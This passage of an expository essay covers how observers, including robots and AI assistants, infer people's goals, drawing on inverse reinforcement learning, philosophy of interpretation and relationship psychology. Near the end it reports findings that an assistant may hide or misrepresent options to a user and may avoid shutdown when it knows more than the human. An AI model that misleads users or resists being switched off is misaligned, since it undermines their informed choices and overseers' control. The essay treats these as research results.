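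A small simulation illustrates how choosing videos by what people finish could leave them worse off. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a service that picks one video a day for each of 150 simulated users. Some features of a video matched what a user enjoyed, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited the user's weaknesses. A system that had information about both and aimed for completed views got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, at roughly −2.4 points per video. A system that chose what each user would enjoy most got only 46% finished and scored about +3. The simulation assumed that cliffhangers were worth nothing to anyone, so it can't show how often real viewing goes against real wishes. A service with only viewing records would have no such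 assumption about what its users value.

### The stranger with no shared language

Philosophers of language had met a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1960, W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "attached rabbit parts" would fit the same occasions. Quine argued that different translations could fit everything the speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sums up the result by saying that there can never be a uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

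Donald Davidson extended the problem from translating words to interpreting the whole person, and called it radical interpretation. If a stranger says a sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can translate it as "it's raining" only by assuming that the stranger has noticed the rain and believes what he is saying. A stranger with bizarre beliefs and one with an unusual language could make identical sounds. The same sounds can fit different combinations of meaning and belief, much as the same behavior can fit different combinations of reward function and planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

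Philosophers address this problem with the principle of charity. Quine advised translators to suspect their translation if it has people asserting startling falsehoods. Davidson went further and held that we can interpret someone only if we assume they are largely rational and mostly right about the world.

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter with far more evidence than any real observer could have. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain, and must work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer. One, charity, requires the interpreter to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, allowing for mistakes that we would also have made with his evidence and upbringing. Another, rationalization, requires those beliefs and desires to provide good reasons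 for what he does. Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl "ought" to want is only our opinion, and replied that it would be no better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

Lewis took these constraints from common sense about people in general, so the interpreter assumes them before observing Karl. In the tea example, Rationalization rules out two of the three explanations, since neither hating tea nor having no preference is a reason to make it. Lewis thought such principles partly define what a desire is. On that view, nobody could secretly hate tea but always work to get it, because someone who reliably steers towards tea and plans around obstacles to it wants tea.

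This is a good reply to the reversed reward function, and probably most readers' reaction to the second row of the table. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the observer needs some assumption beyond simplicity, and Lewis supplied one. He even said that if anyone proved that two different accounts of Karl could perfectly satisfy all the known constraints, he would conclude that some constraint was still missing.

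But real people rarely satisfy the constraints perfectly. Suppose Ana eats a third biscuit and says she wishes she hadn't. We could say that she wanted the biscuit and briefly regretted eating it, or that she wanted to stop at two but was weak-willed. Lewis allowed for cases like this, where no account satisfies every constraint and several compromises do about equally well. His example was a compulsive thief with confused desires.

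In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that the constraints on interpretation are enough to settle what someone wants, even if that person's choices are perfectly consistent. Interpreters with different values will reach different charitable readings of the same person. Decision theory was supposed to solve this problem by deducing beliefs and desires from choices. But in the version that Lewis and Davidson relied on, choices generally fix only the product of the probability someone gives an outcome and the value they place on it. A product of 2 could mean a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10, or a probability of 0.5 and a value of 4. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find that other versions either demand a consistency that ordinary people don't have or require information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts.

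### But people do read one another

People nevertheless seem able to tell what others want by watching them. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer goals even from actions that fail, which is how they know when to step in and help. If Ana pulls at a jammed cupboard door, people assume she wants to open it, not that she enjoys pulling at doors.

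Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that, since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people who agree about each other's aims must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as behaving sensibly. Gorman and Armstrong give an example that people would normally find too obvious to state: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and this is not a good thing.

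Agreement among observers doesn't prove that their assumptions are true. Still, people have some reason to trust these assumptions, because both observer and observed are human, and what one person would want in another's place is a fair first guess at what the other wants. An AI system has to get such assumptions from people. Gorman and Armstrong compare this to training with labelled examples, and suspect that programmers often supply the labels without noticing, by correcting "obvious" errors.

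### How little can an observer assume?

A very weak assumption is enough to rule out the possibility that Ana seeks the worst. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning what works. If the observer assumes only that this person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time, it can infer the best action in each situation, but in general nothing about how the person ranks the other actions. Under the stronger assumption of noisy rationality, the error in the estimated rewards is bounded by an amount that depends on how often the person visited each situation. According to the paper, real people don't meet this assumption, since a perfectly noisily rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

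An observer who assumes less about a person can therefore infer less about what they want. The observer may learn that Ana's first choice is tea without learning whether she would find cocoa nearly as good or unacceptable when the tea runs out. Inference is similarly limited for people who pay attention only as far as it is worth the effort. For them, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives a test that uses their choices in several environments and yields a set of possible reward functions.

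Researchers can also assume a person's goal and infer their beliefs from what they do. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted to win, which let them infer what servers believe about their chances with different serves. The assumption is surely safe in a professional match, but a parent playing a six-year-old may not want to win.

### When the remaining doubt is harmless

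An observer can sometimes act well without knowing someone's exact reward function. If Ana values tea at 2 instead of 1 and coffee at −2 instead of −1, the robot should still make tea. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a test. A reward function is partially identifiable when even unlimited data would only narrow it down to a group of candidates. The data are good enough for a task if every candidate in the group leads to the same answer for that task.

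By this test, most kinds of data they examined are good enough for working out the best course of action in the environment the data came from. They may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose Ana's toaster burns half of all slices, and her behaviour shows that using it is worth 1 point to her on average. She may value golden toast at 2 and burnt toast at 0, or golden toast at −8 and burnt toast at 10, since both pairs average 1. With the old toaster, the difference doesn't affect what she should do. But if the robot buys her a toaster that never burns anything, making toast is worth either 2 points or −8.

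Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When rewards can depend on how an action turns out, and the new environment changes the odds of those outcomes, the old data may put no limit on what the affected actions are worth. This is still the ordinary kind of ambiguity, so watching Ana use the new toaster would reduce it. To decide beforehand whether to buy one, a robot has to rely on other knowledge, such as the fact that hardly anyone likes burnt toast.

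Their results also assume that the learning algorithm has the right model of the planner, and they acknowledge that human behaviour rarely fits the standard models. The test still works without that assumption. The three explanations of Ana's tea fail the test because the robot should make tea under the first, coffee under the second, and either one under the third.

### Is speech an exception?

Listening to Ana does not solve the problem, because speech is also behavior. A complete policy, like the table in Christiano's problem, includes what she would say in reply to any question. If Ana hated tea but always sought the outcome she liked least, she would say "tea, please" to get it. If the robot asked whether she really meant it, she would say yes.

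In the first section, Ana's answer raised the odds that she wanted tea only because the robot assumed her answers are usually right. If the robot had assumed they are usually wrong, the same answer would have lowered the odds.

In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter first treats Karl's utterances like the rest of his behaviour and works out his beliefs and desires from all of it. The interpreter assigns meanings to his sentences only after that, using a separate constraint, Truthfulness, which holds that speakers generally try not to utter a sentence unless it is true and expect the same of others.

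So the argument applies to speech too, but speech changes which assumption the observer needs. The observer has to assume that a person usually means what she says, rather than that she usually does what is best for her, and for many people this is easier to believe. Speech also lets the observer learn things that would be very hard to infer from movements. Ana can say, for example, that the third biscuit was a lapse. The robot still has to decide whether to believe her, and people have only limited knowledge of their own aims, but her words are evidence about which parts of her behaviour she regards as mistakes.

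### Searching a world model for the goal

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 research programme for newcomers to AI alignment, describes a way to infer a person's goals from an AI system's own knowledge. The system first learns a world model that predicts its next observation, and its designers judge the model only by accuracy. One program then searches this model for the human operator and estimates the operator's policy, including in situations that have never happened. Another converts the policy into probabilities over utility functions, which serve the same purpose here as reward functions. Finally, the system searches for actions that lead to outcomes the operator would value.

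The step from policy to utility function is where Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies. A reader raised this in the comments, and the proposal's authors answered that they avoid the problem by assuming that the operator is intelligent, meaning good at getting what they want. In its simplest form, their rule for a utility function U is:

P(U | policy) ∝ prior(U) / P(a random policy does at least as well under U)

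The prior favours simple utility functions. The denominator is small when the operator scores much higher on U than someone acting at random would.

Suppose we apply the rule to ten breakfasts at which Ana always chose tea. If she loves tea, a random policy does as well as hers only by picking tea all ten times, with probability 1 in 1,024. If she hates tea, every policy does at least as well as hers, so the probability is 1. With equal priors, the rule favours loving tea by 1,024 to 1. It also favours loving tea over having no preference, unless the zero reward function's simplicity gives it an advantage of more than ten bits.

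The rule therefore rejects the reversed explanation because of a built-in assumption, much like Lewis's Rationalization. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't determine how intelligent the robot should take Ana to be. She would be perfect by the standard of a utility function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does, third biscuit included, and only the prior's preference for simplicity counts against that function. The paper proposing the rule suggests that simplicity and intelligence will need different weights, and that the best balance could be found by trial on simpler test agents. If intelligence gets too much weight, the robot will mistake Ana's lapses for wishes, and if it gets too little, the robot will mistake some of her odder wishes for lapses.

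The proposal also needs a way to find the operator. The researchers who developed it worried that the search might instead turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, all of which could look like more competent agents with simpler goals. They did not know how to list the computations inside a neural network's world model, and one of them came to see this as the key difficulty. They thought that people are probably close enough to maximising some utility function for the approach to work, but called that an empirical question. To test the answer on a real person, they would need another way of knowing what that person wants.

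## Watching someone who wants to be understood, or wants not to be

Someone who knows they are being watched may choose actions for what those actions reveal as well as for what they achieve. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is only making dinner works efficiently, but a cook who is teaching a beginner makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat.

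A teacher's examples need to be both correct and unlikely to mislead. Someone teaching the idea of even numbers could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. A random draw is equally likely to produce either set, but the repeated 2 would probably make a learner think the lesson was about the number 2.

### One round of teaching

The model that Ho and colleagues use starts with a literal learner, who assumes that people only do things and never show them. The teacher works out how strongly each action would make this learner believe in the true goal, and chooses accordingly:

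P(action | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | action, literal learner)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most revealing action. If α is 1, she chooses actions in proportion to the belief each would produce, and as α grows, she chooses the most revealing one more often. A learner who knows that she is teaching uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem.

Suppose Ana's kitchen floor is three tiles by four, with a table covering the middle two. That leaves a ring of ten tiles. If she goes right, she reaches the watering can after two moves and the kettle after four. If she goes left, she reaches the kettle after six moves and the can after eight. The quickest way to either object starts to the right, so only the longer route to the left can make it clear from the first step that she wants the kettle.

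We start with Ana just walking, and set β in the noisily rational model to 1. She goes left with probability 0.12 if she wants the kettle, because that route takes two extra moves, and 0.0025 if she wants the can, because it then takes six extra moves. With equal priors, a literal robot gives the kettle a probability of 0.98 if it sees her go left and 0.47 if it sees her go right.

Now suppose she wants to show the robot that she is after the kettle, and α is 1. She goes left with probability 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.47) = 0.68. If she wants the can, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.96 that she goes right. A robot that expects her to show her goal uses these probabilities instead of the old ones.

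| Ana sets off | Kettle, according to a literal robot | Kettle, according to a robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Right | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The robot that expects teaching learns much more from the ordinary route, because Ana would probably have taken the detour if she had wanted the kettle. It is slightly less sure when she goes left, because a teacher who chooses in proportion will occasionally pick a misleading action. If either robot guesses the likelier goal, it will be right 56% of the time when Ana is just walking and 82% when she is showing her goal.

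The formula gives no weight to Ana's two extra moves once she has decided to teach. A real person in a hurry would weigh them against the benefit of being understood.

### Showing and doing

To find out whether people teach like this, Ho and colleagues gave 60 online volunteers a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. People showing a partner the goal entered it from the more revealing side in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task, even though the route shouldn't have mattered much because reaching a goal already reveals where it is. For one goal, some of the people showing a partner also swerved in a way the model had not predicted, perhaps to signal that they were heading directly for it.

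The second experiment used another 60 volunteers and tiles in three colours, each of which could be safe or lose the player points. People who were showing walked over a greater variety of safe colours and returned more often to tiles they had already visited, 1.38 times on average against 0.10 in the other group. Walking in circles on purple tiles is a good way to demonstrate that purple is safe, though it looks like confusion to a keyhole observer. The two groups won about the same number of points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which did not model teaching, inferred the values of the tiles more accurately from the showing group.

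### Assistance games

Someone who is teaching usually wants the observer to act on what it learns. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. If she wants coffee, the robot aims for her to have coffee, not to drink it itself. The shared reward gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although the rules don't mention teaching or learning.

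They use the game to show that a robot can learn poorly from watching an expert perform a task optimally. A human makes two items of office supplies, and a robot that has watched her then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she preferred staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best policy is to make one of each whenever she values a paperclip between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

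In a simulated navigation task, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot watching learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator that chose its path to help the robot infer the reward function also visited the second-best area. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after this second kind of demonstration. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. If it assumed perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show the robot which one was correct.

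These solutions assume the two players can agree on their strategies before the human learns what she wants. Real people and robots usually can't do that, so the robot needs a model of how the human behaves, and the problem from the previous section returns.

### From toy grids to houses

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10^400, set in a version of Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without having seen the design. The assistant learns to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and it uses both predictions to plan.

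The researchers tried eight models of the human. The two that assumed people pursue their goal nearly optimally predicted real players badly and built much faster than the players did. The researchers chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five real players, recorded both alone and with a human assistant. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the partner about 65 of 245 actions. In a study, real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

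Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how well a human and an assistant can learn to work together over many rounds when the human's preference may change every round and the assistant sees only her action and the reward that follows. They give efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The problem is hard because each of the human's actions has to both advance the task and inform the assistant. The assistant does see the reward, though, which is evidence that someone merely watching Ana would lack.

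Researchers have also applied assistance games to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats messages as moves in the game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant without trying to infer the person's goal. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the design decisions to the person.

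### Guessing wrong about whether someone is teaching

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a small building game to show how much a robot can gain by expecting the human to teach it. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

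Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the human wants the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. Someone building alone would do that every time for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. A literal robot therefore raises the probability to only 0.33, however rational it thinks she is, and puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way.

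A robot that expects a person to be teaching it reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put a block on top, where only the tall shape needs one. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape, and the more rational it assumes the person is, the closer it comes to certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible play in any game where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

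But the human may not be signalling. If she wants the tall shape and thinks only about the blocks, she will put hers at the side half the time, and the robot that expects teaching will then build the wrong thing. Using the same prior of 0.2 as the true share of people who want the wide shape, and taking everyone to be fully rational, these are the shares of shapes that come out wrong:

| | Human is just building | Human is signalling |
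|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Robot that expects teaching | 40% | 0% |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four pairings come out in this order, apart from ties, in every game where the players share a payoff. The proof needs only three comparisons. With a teaching human, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal one. With a literal robot, a human who adapts to it does at least as well as one who doesn't. With a literal human, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching. Mistaking a literal human for a teacher is therefore never better than the reverse mistake, and is often worse.

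In Ana's kitchen, the same mistake makes the robot overconfident. If she is just walking and sets off to the right, the kettle is her goal 47% of the time, but the robot that expects her to be teaching puts the probability at 25%. A literal robot watching a teacher makes the opposite error and learns too little.

Milli and Dragan then tested both kinds of robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As expected, the literal robot was more accurate with people who were just doing the task. It was also slightly more accurate with people who were trying to teach, though that difference could be due to chance. Part of the reason is that people instructed to teach don't all teach the way the model predicts. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were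 just doing the task. In a simulated population where only 70% taught, the accuracy of the teaching-model robot fell to 90%. It still beat the literal robot there, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan construct a case where the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring goals. The better predictor has the frequency of each action exactly right, but the robot assumes that two goals are equally common when one is twice as common as the other. The worse model contains an error that partly cancels the effect of that mistaken assumption. The example is somewhat contrived, but robots do often start with equal priors because nothing better is available.

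Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a robot which expects teaching gives people a way to get what they want. Nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot, but someone who has seen the robot that expects teaching make a mistake can work out its convention and use it next time. This argument is fair for a robot that someone uses every day, but weaker for one that meets a stranger once. They tested the method only by calculation, so it is still unknown how quickly people would learn such a convention.

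### Someone who would rather not be read

A small suspicion of deceit can cancel strong evidence. When Ana went left around the table, the literal robot gave the kettle a probability of 0.98. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants to fool it, in which case she will always set off in the direction that suggests the wrong goal. She then goes left with probability 0.107 if she wants the kettle and 0.102 if she wants the can. The probability of the kettle falls to 0.51, so the robot learns almost nothing from her detour.

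This assumes that she would walk eight moves instead of two to deceive the observer. Few people would do that to hide a watering can. The effort needed to lay a convincing false trail is the observer's main protection. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, by Ang, Chan and colleagues, includes this effort in a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker walks towards one of several targets and loses points for each step, plus a penalty for each step during which the defender is guarding the right target. The attacker therefore has to weigh a direct route, which may reveal the target early, against a longer one that gives the defender more time.

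Sometimes an attacker can hide their target without taking a longer path. On one of the grids Ang and colleagues use, any shortest path to one target is also the beginning of a shortest path to another, so the defender can't tell on the way which target the attacker is heading for. Blocking three moves there forces anyone taking a shortest path to reveal their target within two steps. An attacker who knows about the defender might not take a shortest path, so Ang and colleagues look for the defence that does best against the attacker's best reply. To keep the calculation manageable, they consider only defences that depend on the attacker's current position. These defences ignore the attacker's earlier steps, which are most of what a keyhole observer relies on, and they leave open whether a defence that used those steps would do better.

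In *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka describe two ways to notice hostile plans. An observer who knows what an attack looks like can search for it, for instance by watching for someone who leaves a suitcase in a crowded area. Where examples are rare, as with attacks on airports, the observer can instead list normal behaviour and flag whatever doesn't fit. A flag gives the observer a reason to look closer, but it doesn't show what the person intends.

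Hostile plans are also rare, and the most likely explanation of an odd action is usually innocent. An observer who ignores every unlikely threat will miss the real ones, but investigating them all would raise many false alarms. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka therefore rank explanations by their expected harm to the observer. Suppose a string of computer commands has a 2% chance of being an attack, and a successful attack would do 500 times as much damage as a false alarm. Ignoring the commands would then do ten times as much damage as a false alarm, on average, so the observer should treat them as an attack even while believing they are probably innocent.

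The method is limited to keyhole recognition, so it doesn't cover adversaries who adapt to being watched. Someone who knows what the observer counts as normal can act that way for as long as possible. This may still help the observer, since an attacker who has to behave like an ordinary passenger until the last minute can do less in the meantime.

### An assistant that hides things to help

So far the human has seen everything the robot sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever obscure her view. An action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but left her better informed. They find three reasons why the best assistant may interfere, each with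 its own assumptions.

One reason for an assistant to interfere with what a user sees is that it knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of a piece of software. The assistant knows which ones will work on her machine, but it can influence her only by removing entries from the list. It should remove the versions that won't work. If she knows that it removes only those, the shorter list tells her more than the full one would. An assistant that could send her messages freely would never need to interfere for this reason. Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always a best pair of strategies without interference, if interference is judged by what she can learn from what she sees, given the assistant's whole policy.

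Private information also affects whether an assistant lets people switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that an assistant that knows more than a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the assistant defer to the human less.

Human error is another reason, even if neither side has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a manual that gives the exact values or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0. If she is noisily rational and β is 1, she picks correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. With the manual, she picks correctly 73% of the time when the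 better setting is worth 1, and her average falls to 3.86.

This result depends entirely on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their formula doesn't include length or effort. An assistant that took the noisily rational model too literally could withhold details from someone who would have used them well.

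The remaining reason is that the assistant wants to learn what the user prefers. She is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one built around graphics chips, and it doesn't know which she prefers. If it makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine, it will learn her preference from her choice. The robot that left the kale to the cook also set up a choice that would reveal a preference, but here the assistant misrepresents one of the options.

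The trick works only if she picks whatever looks best to her at that moment, without trying to send a message. It is unnecessary if she chooses with the assistant's inference in mind, or if the two can communicate freely. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before every decision would be a nuisance when there are many decisions. But once she finds out that some of her options were fake, she may start choosing with the assistant in mind, and it can no longer assume that she takes the screen at face value.

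## What a shared past adds between people, and where it misleads

Someone who has known a person for years has evidence that a newcomer can't get from a few minutes of watching. In Ana's kitchen, one remembered fact about Sundays changed the robot's estimate almost as much as a direct answer did. But the robot's memory was correct and up to date, and people often overestimate how accurate their beliefs about their friends, partners and parents are.

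### Habits, quirks and common ground

The fact about Sundays improved the robot's prior, but a shared past can also improve the likelihood. Suppose Ana's kettle doesn't fit under the tap, so she usually fills it from the jug. The chance that she fetches the jug when she wants tea is then 0.7 instead of 0.2. A robot that knows only this about her starts from the general prior of 0.6 for tea and lowers its estimate to 0.57 when she takes the jug. A robot that doesn't know it lowers its estimate to 0.27. Speech works the same way. If Ana tends to say "fine" when she means no, her sister should treat the word as evidence of a no.

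People with a shared past also have common ground, a term associated with the psychologist Herbert Clark for the facts that two people both know and that each knows the other knows. Some of it comes from belonging to the same community, as when two nurses use the same abbreviations, and some from experiences the two people had together. Suppose Ana calls her balcony plants "the children". She can tell her sister, who was there when the joke began, that she is off to see to the children, but she wouldn't say it to a new neighbour. If the neighbour had secretly read her diary, he would understand the remark, but she still wouldn't say it to him because she doesn't know he has read it. For the same reason, having a file of Ana's records doesn't give anyone, including a language model, a shared history with her.

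*What is Functional Communication?*, a paper on helping people whose language is impaired by aphasia, collects evidence that common ground changes how people talk. Healthy people use shorter and more informal language with partners they know. With strangers they gesture more, possibly to avoid misunderstandings. When Boyle and colleagues gave pairs a joint task, those who knew each other took more turns and used more words, but interrupted each other less and communicated more efficiently.

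Some common ground is about how to hold a conversation. In *When three's a crowd*, groups of three described images none of them had seen before. Groups of friends began no better than groups of strangers, presumably because nothing in their past had given them names for the images. But friends did better when the pattern of communication made it hard for all three to settle on the same names. The paper attributes this to ground rules that friends share, such as what to do when two people have been using different words for the same thing.

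### What friends and partners get right

*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a study by Stinson and Ickes (1992), which found that male friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than male strangers did. The friends talked more and were more alike, but neither difference explained the result. Their advantage was mainly in inferring thoughts about events in another place or time. When a man goes quiet, for example, only a friend is likely to know that his father is having an operation that afternoon. Thomas and Fletcher (2003) later found that dating partners were even more accurate than friends.

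Practice may help in long marriages too. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2024), in *Age Differences in Women's Empathic Accuracy Within Long-Term Marriages*, asked 154 couples to discuss a disagreement for 15 minutes. Husbands and wives then watched the recording and turned a dial to rate how positive or negative they, or their spouse, had felt at each moment. Wives in their sixties tracked their husbands' feelings more accurately than wives in their forties. Women who had been married longer were also more accurate, but they tended to be older, so the effects of practice and age can't be separated in this study. Husbands' accuracy was not associated with age.

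A person can also become easier to read even if the observer gets no better at reading people. *A longitudinal study of the development of emotional deception detection* followed 45 pairs of new friends. One friend in each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips and showed either real or faked feelings. The other friend guessed which feelings were real, both for the friend and for a stranger, one month into the friendship and again at six months. The guesses were more accurate for friends than for strangers, and this advantage grew among close friends. Most of the growth came from a change in how the friend being judged communicated. An outsider who learned everything the observing friend had learned might therefore gain much less, because the person being judged would not have adapted to the outsider.

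### Growing surer without growing more accurate

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, tested what dating partners know about each other. They recruited 80 couples in Texas who had been dating for between three weeks and six years. Most of their analysis used 57 couples, mainly because they left out those who lived together. One partner filled in four questionnaires, and the other predicted the answers and rated how likely each prediction was to be right. To find out how much of the accuracy came from knowing the individual, they also compared people's predictions with the answers of someone else's partner, chosen at random.

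| Questionnaire | Accuracy, real couples | Accuracy, random pairings | Link between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual history | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Self-esteem | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Abilities and looks | 0.52 | 0.28 | −0.09 |
| Favourite activities | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

All the numbers are correlations. The random pairings score well above zero because many people answer such questions in similar ways. Real couples scored higher than random pairings on every questionnaire, so the partners did know something about each other as individuals. The gap was smallest on self-esteem, at 0.59 against 0.49, yet that was the only questionnaire on which more confident partners also tended to be more accurate.

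Closer partners were more confident in their answers about each other on all four questionnaires, and partners who had been together longer were more confident about sexual history. Neither closeness nor time together predicted how well someone could reproduce their partner's pattern of answers. On a second measure of accuracy, closeness clearly helped only with the questionnaire on favourite activities, and time together did not clearly help with any. People thought they had given exactly the right answer for about 22 of the 37 activities, but they had done so for about 11.

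Couples who feel they don't know each other may split up early, which would make the surviving couples look more confident. Swann and Gill therefore followed 40 college roommates who had been strangers at the start of term. Over six weeks, average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Accuracy, averaged over four questionnaires, rose from 0.42 to 0.47, which could be due to chance. The roommates felt they knew each other better before their accuracy had clearly improved, though the sample is too small to rule out that they had learned something.

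Swann and Gill argue that confidence can rise without accuracy because people base it on how rich their picture of someone is, meaning how much they know and how well it fits together. In a third study, 55 people in relationships described their partners and predicted their partners' answers. Those in longer or closer relationships had richer pictures, and people with richer pictures were more confident.

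In *On the Genesis of Confidence*, Gill, Swann and Silvera tested how information affects confidence by controlling what students learned about a stranger. The students watched a taped interview, then predicted the person's sexual history and opinion of their own abilities. Some heard only about the person's studies, career plans and home town. Others also heard the person agree or disagree with 15 statements, such as whether a bad test result made them miserable. Students who heard the extra material and knew beforehand what they would have to judge were the most confident. The researchers conclude that richer information raises confidence even when it doesn't improve accuracy, and that details that only seem relevant also have this effect. For example, learning that a man likes mystery films may feel like evidence of his intelligence.

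By Bayes' theorem, a detail is not evidence about someone's goal if it is equally probable whichever goal they have. Ana's sister may know which shop sells the good Darjeeling and who gave Ana the watering can. She knows more about Ana as a result, but neither fact is evidence about why Ana has just picked up a jug.

### Taking less care with a friend

Closeness can also make people less careful. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) had students move objects around a set of 16 slots on instructions from a friend or a stranger. The students knew that five of the slots were hidden from the person giving instructions. When that person asked for "the mouse", meaning a computer mouse, the student might also see a toy mouse in one of the hidden slots. Students looked at the hidden object at least once about as often with a friend (63%) as with a stranger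 (65%). But with a friend they took longer to dismiss it, and they grabbed it on 24% of trials, compared with 15% with a stranger.

The same researchers then tested 24 married couples, together for 14 years on average, two couples at a time, with everyone facing away from the others. A speaker read out ambiguous phrases such as "What have you been up to?", trying to convey one of four listed meanings, which for this phrase ranged from friendly interest to suspicion of an affair. The researchers did not find that spouses picked the right meaning more often than strangers did. Yet speakers rated their confidence that their spouse had understood at 6.3 out of 10, against 5.0 for the strangers, and listeners were similarly overconfident about their spouses. When student couples played the game, partners did slightly better than strangers, though that could be chance.

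The game took away faces, surroundings and any chance to ask "what do you mean?", all of which spouses normally have. Savitsky and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to admit confusion to a friend, and that two people who work closely together on one kind of task may communicate very well within it. They expect trouble when the pair move on to an unfamiliar task and assume they will understand each other just as well. Similarly, according to *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), the closeness of two languages increases people's illusion that they have understood.

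### Choosing for a relative

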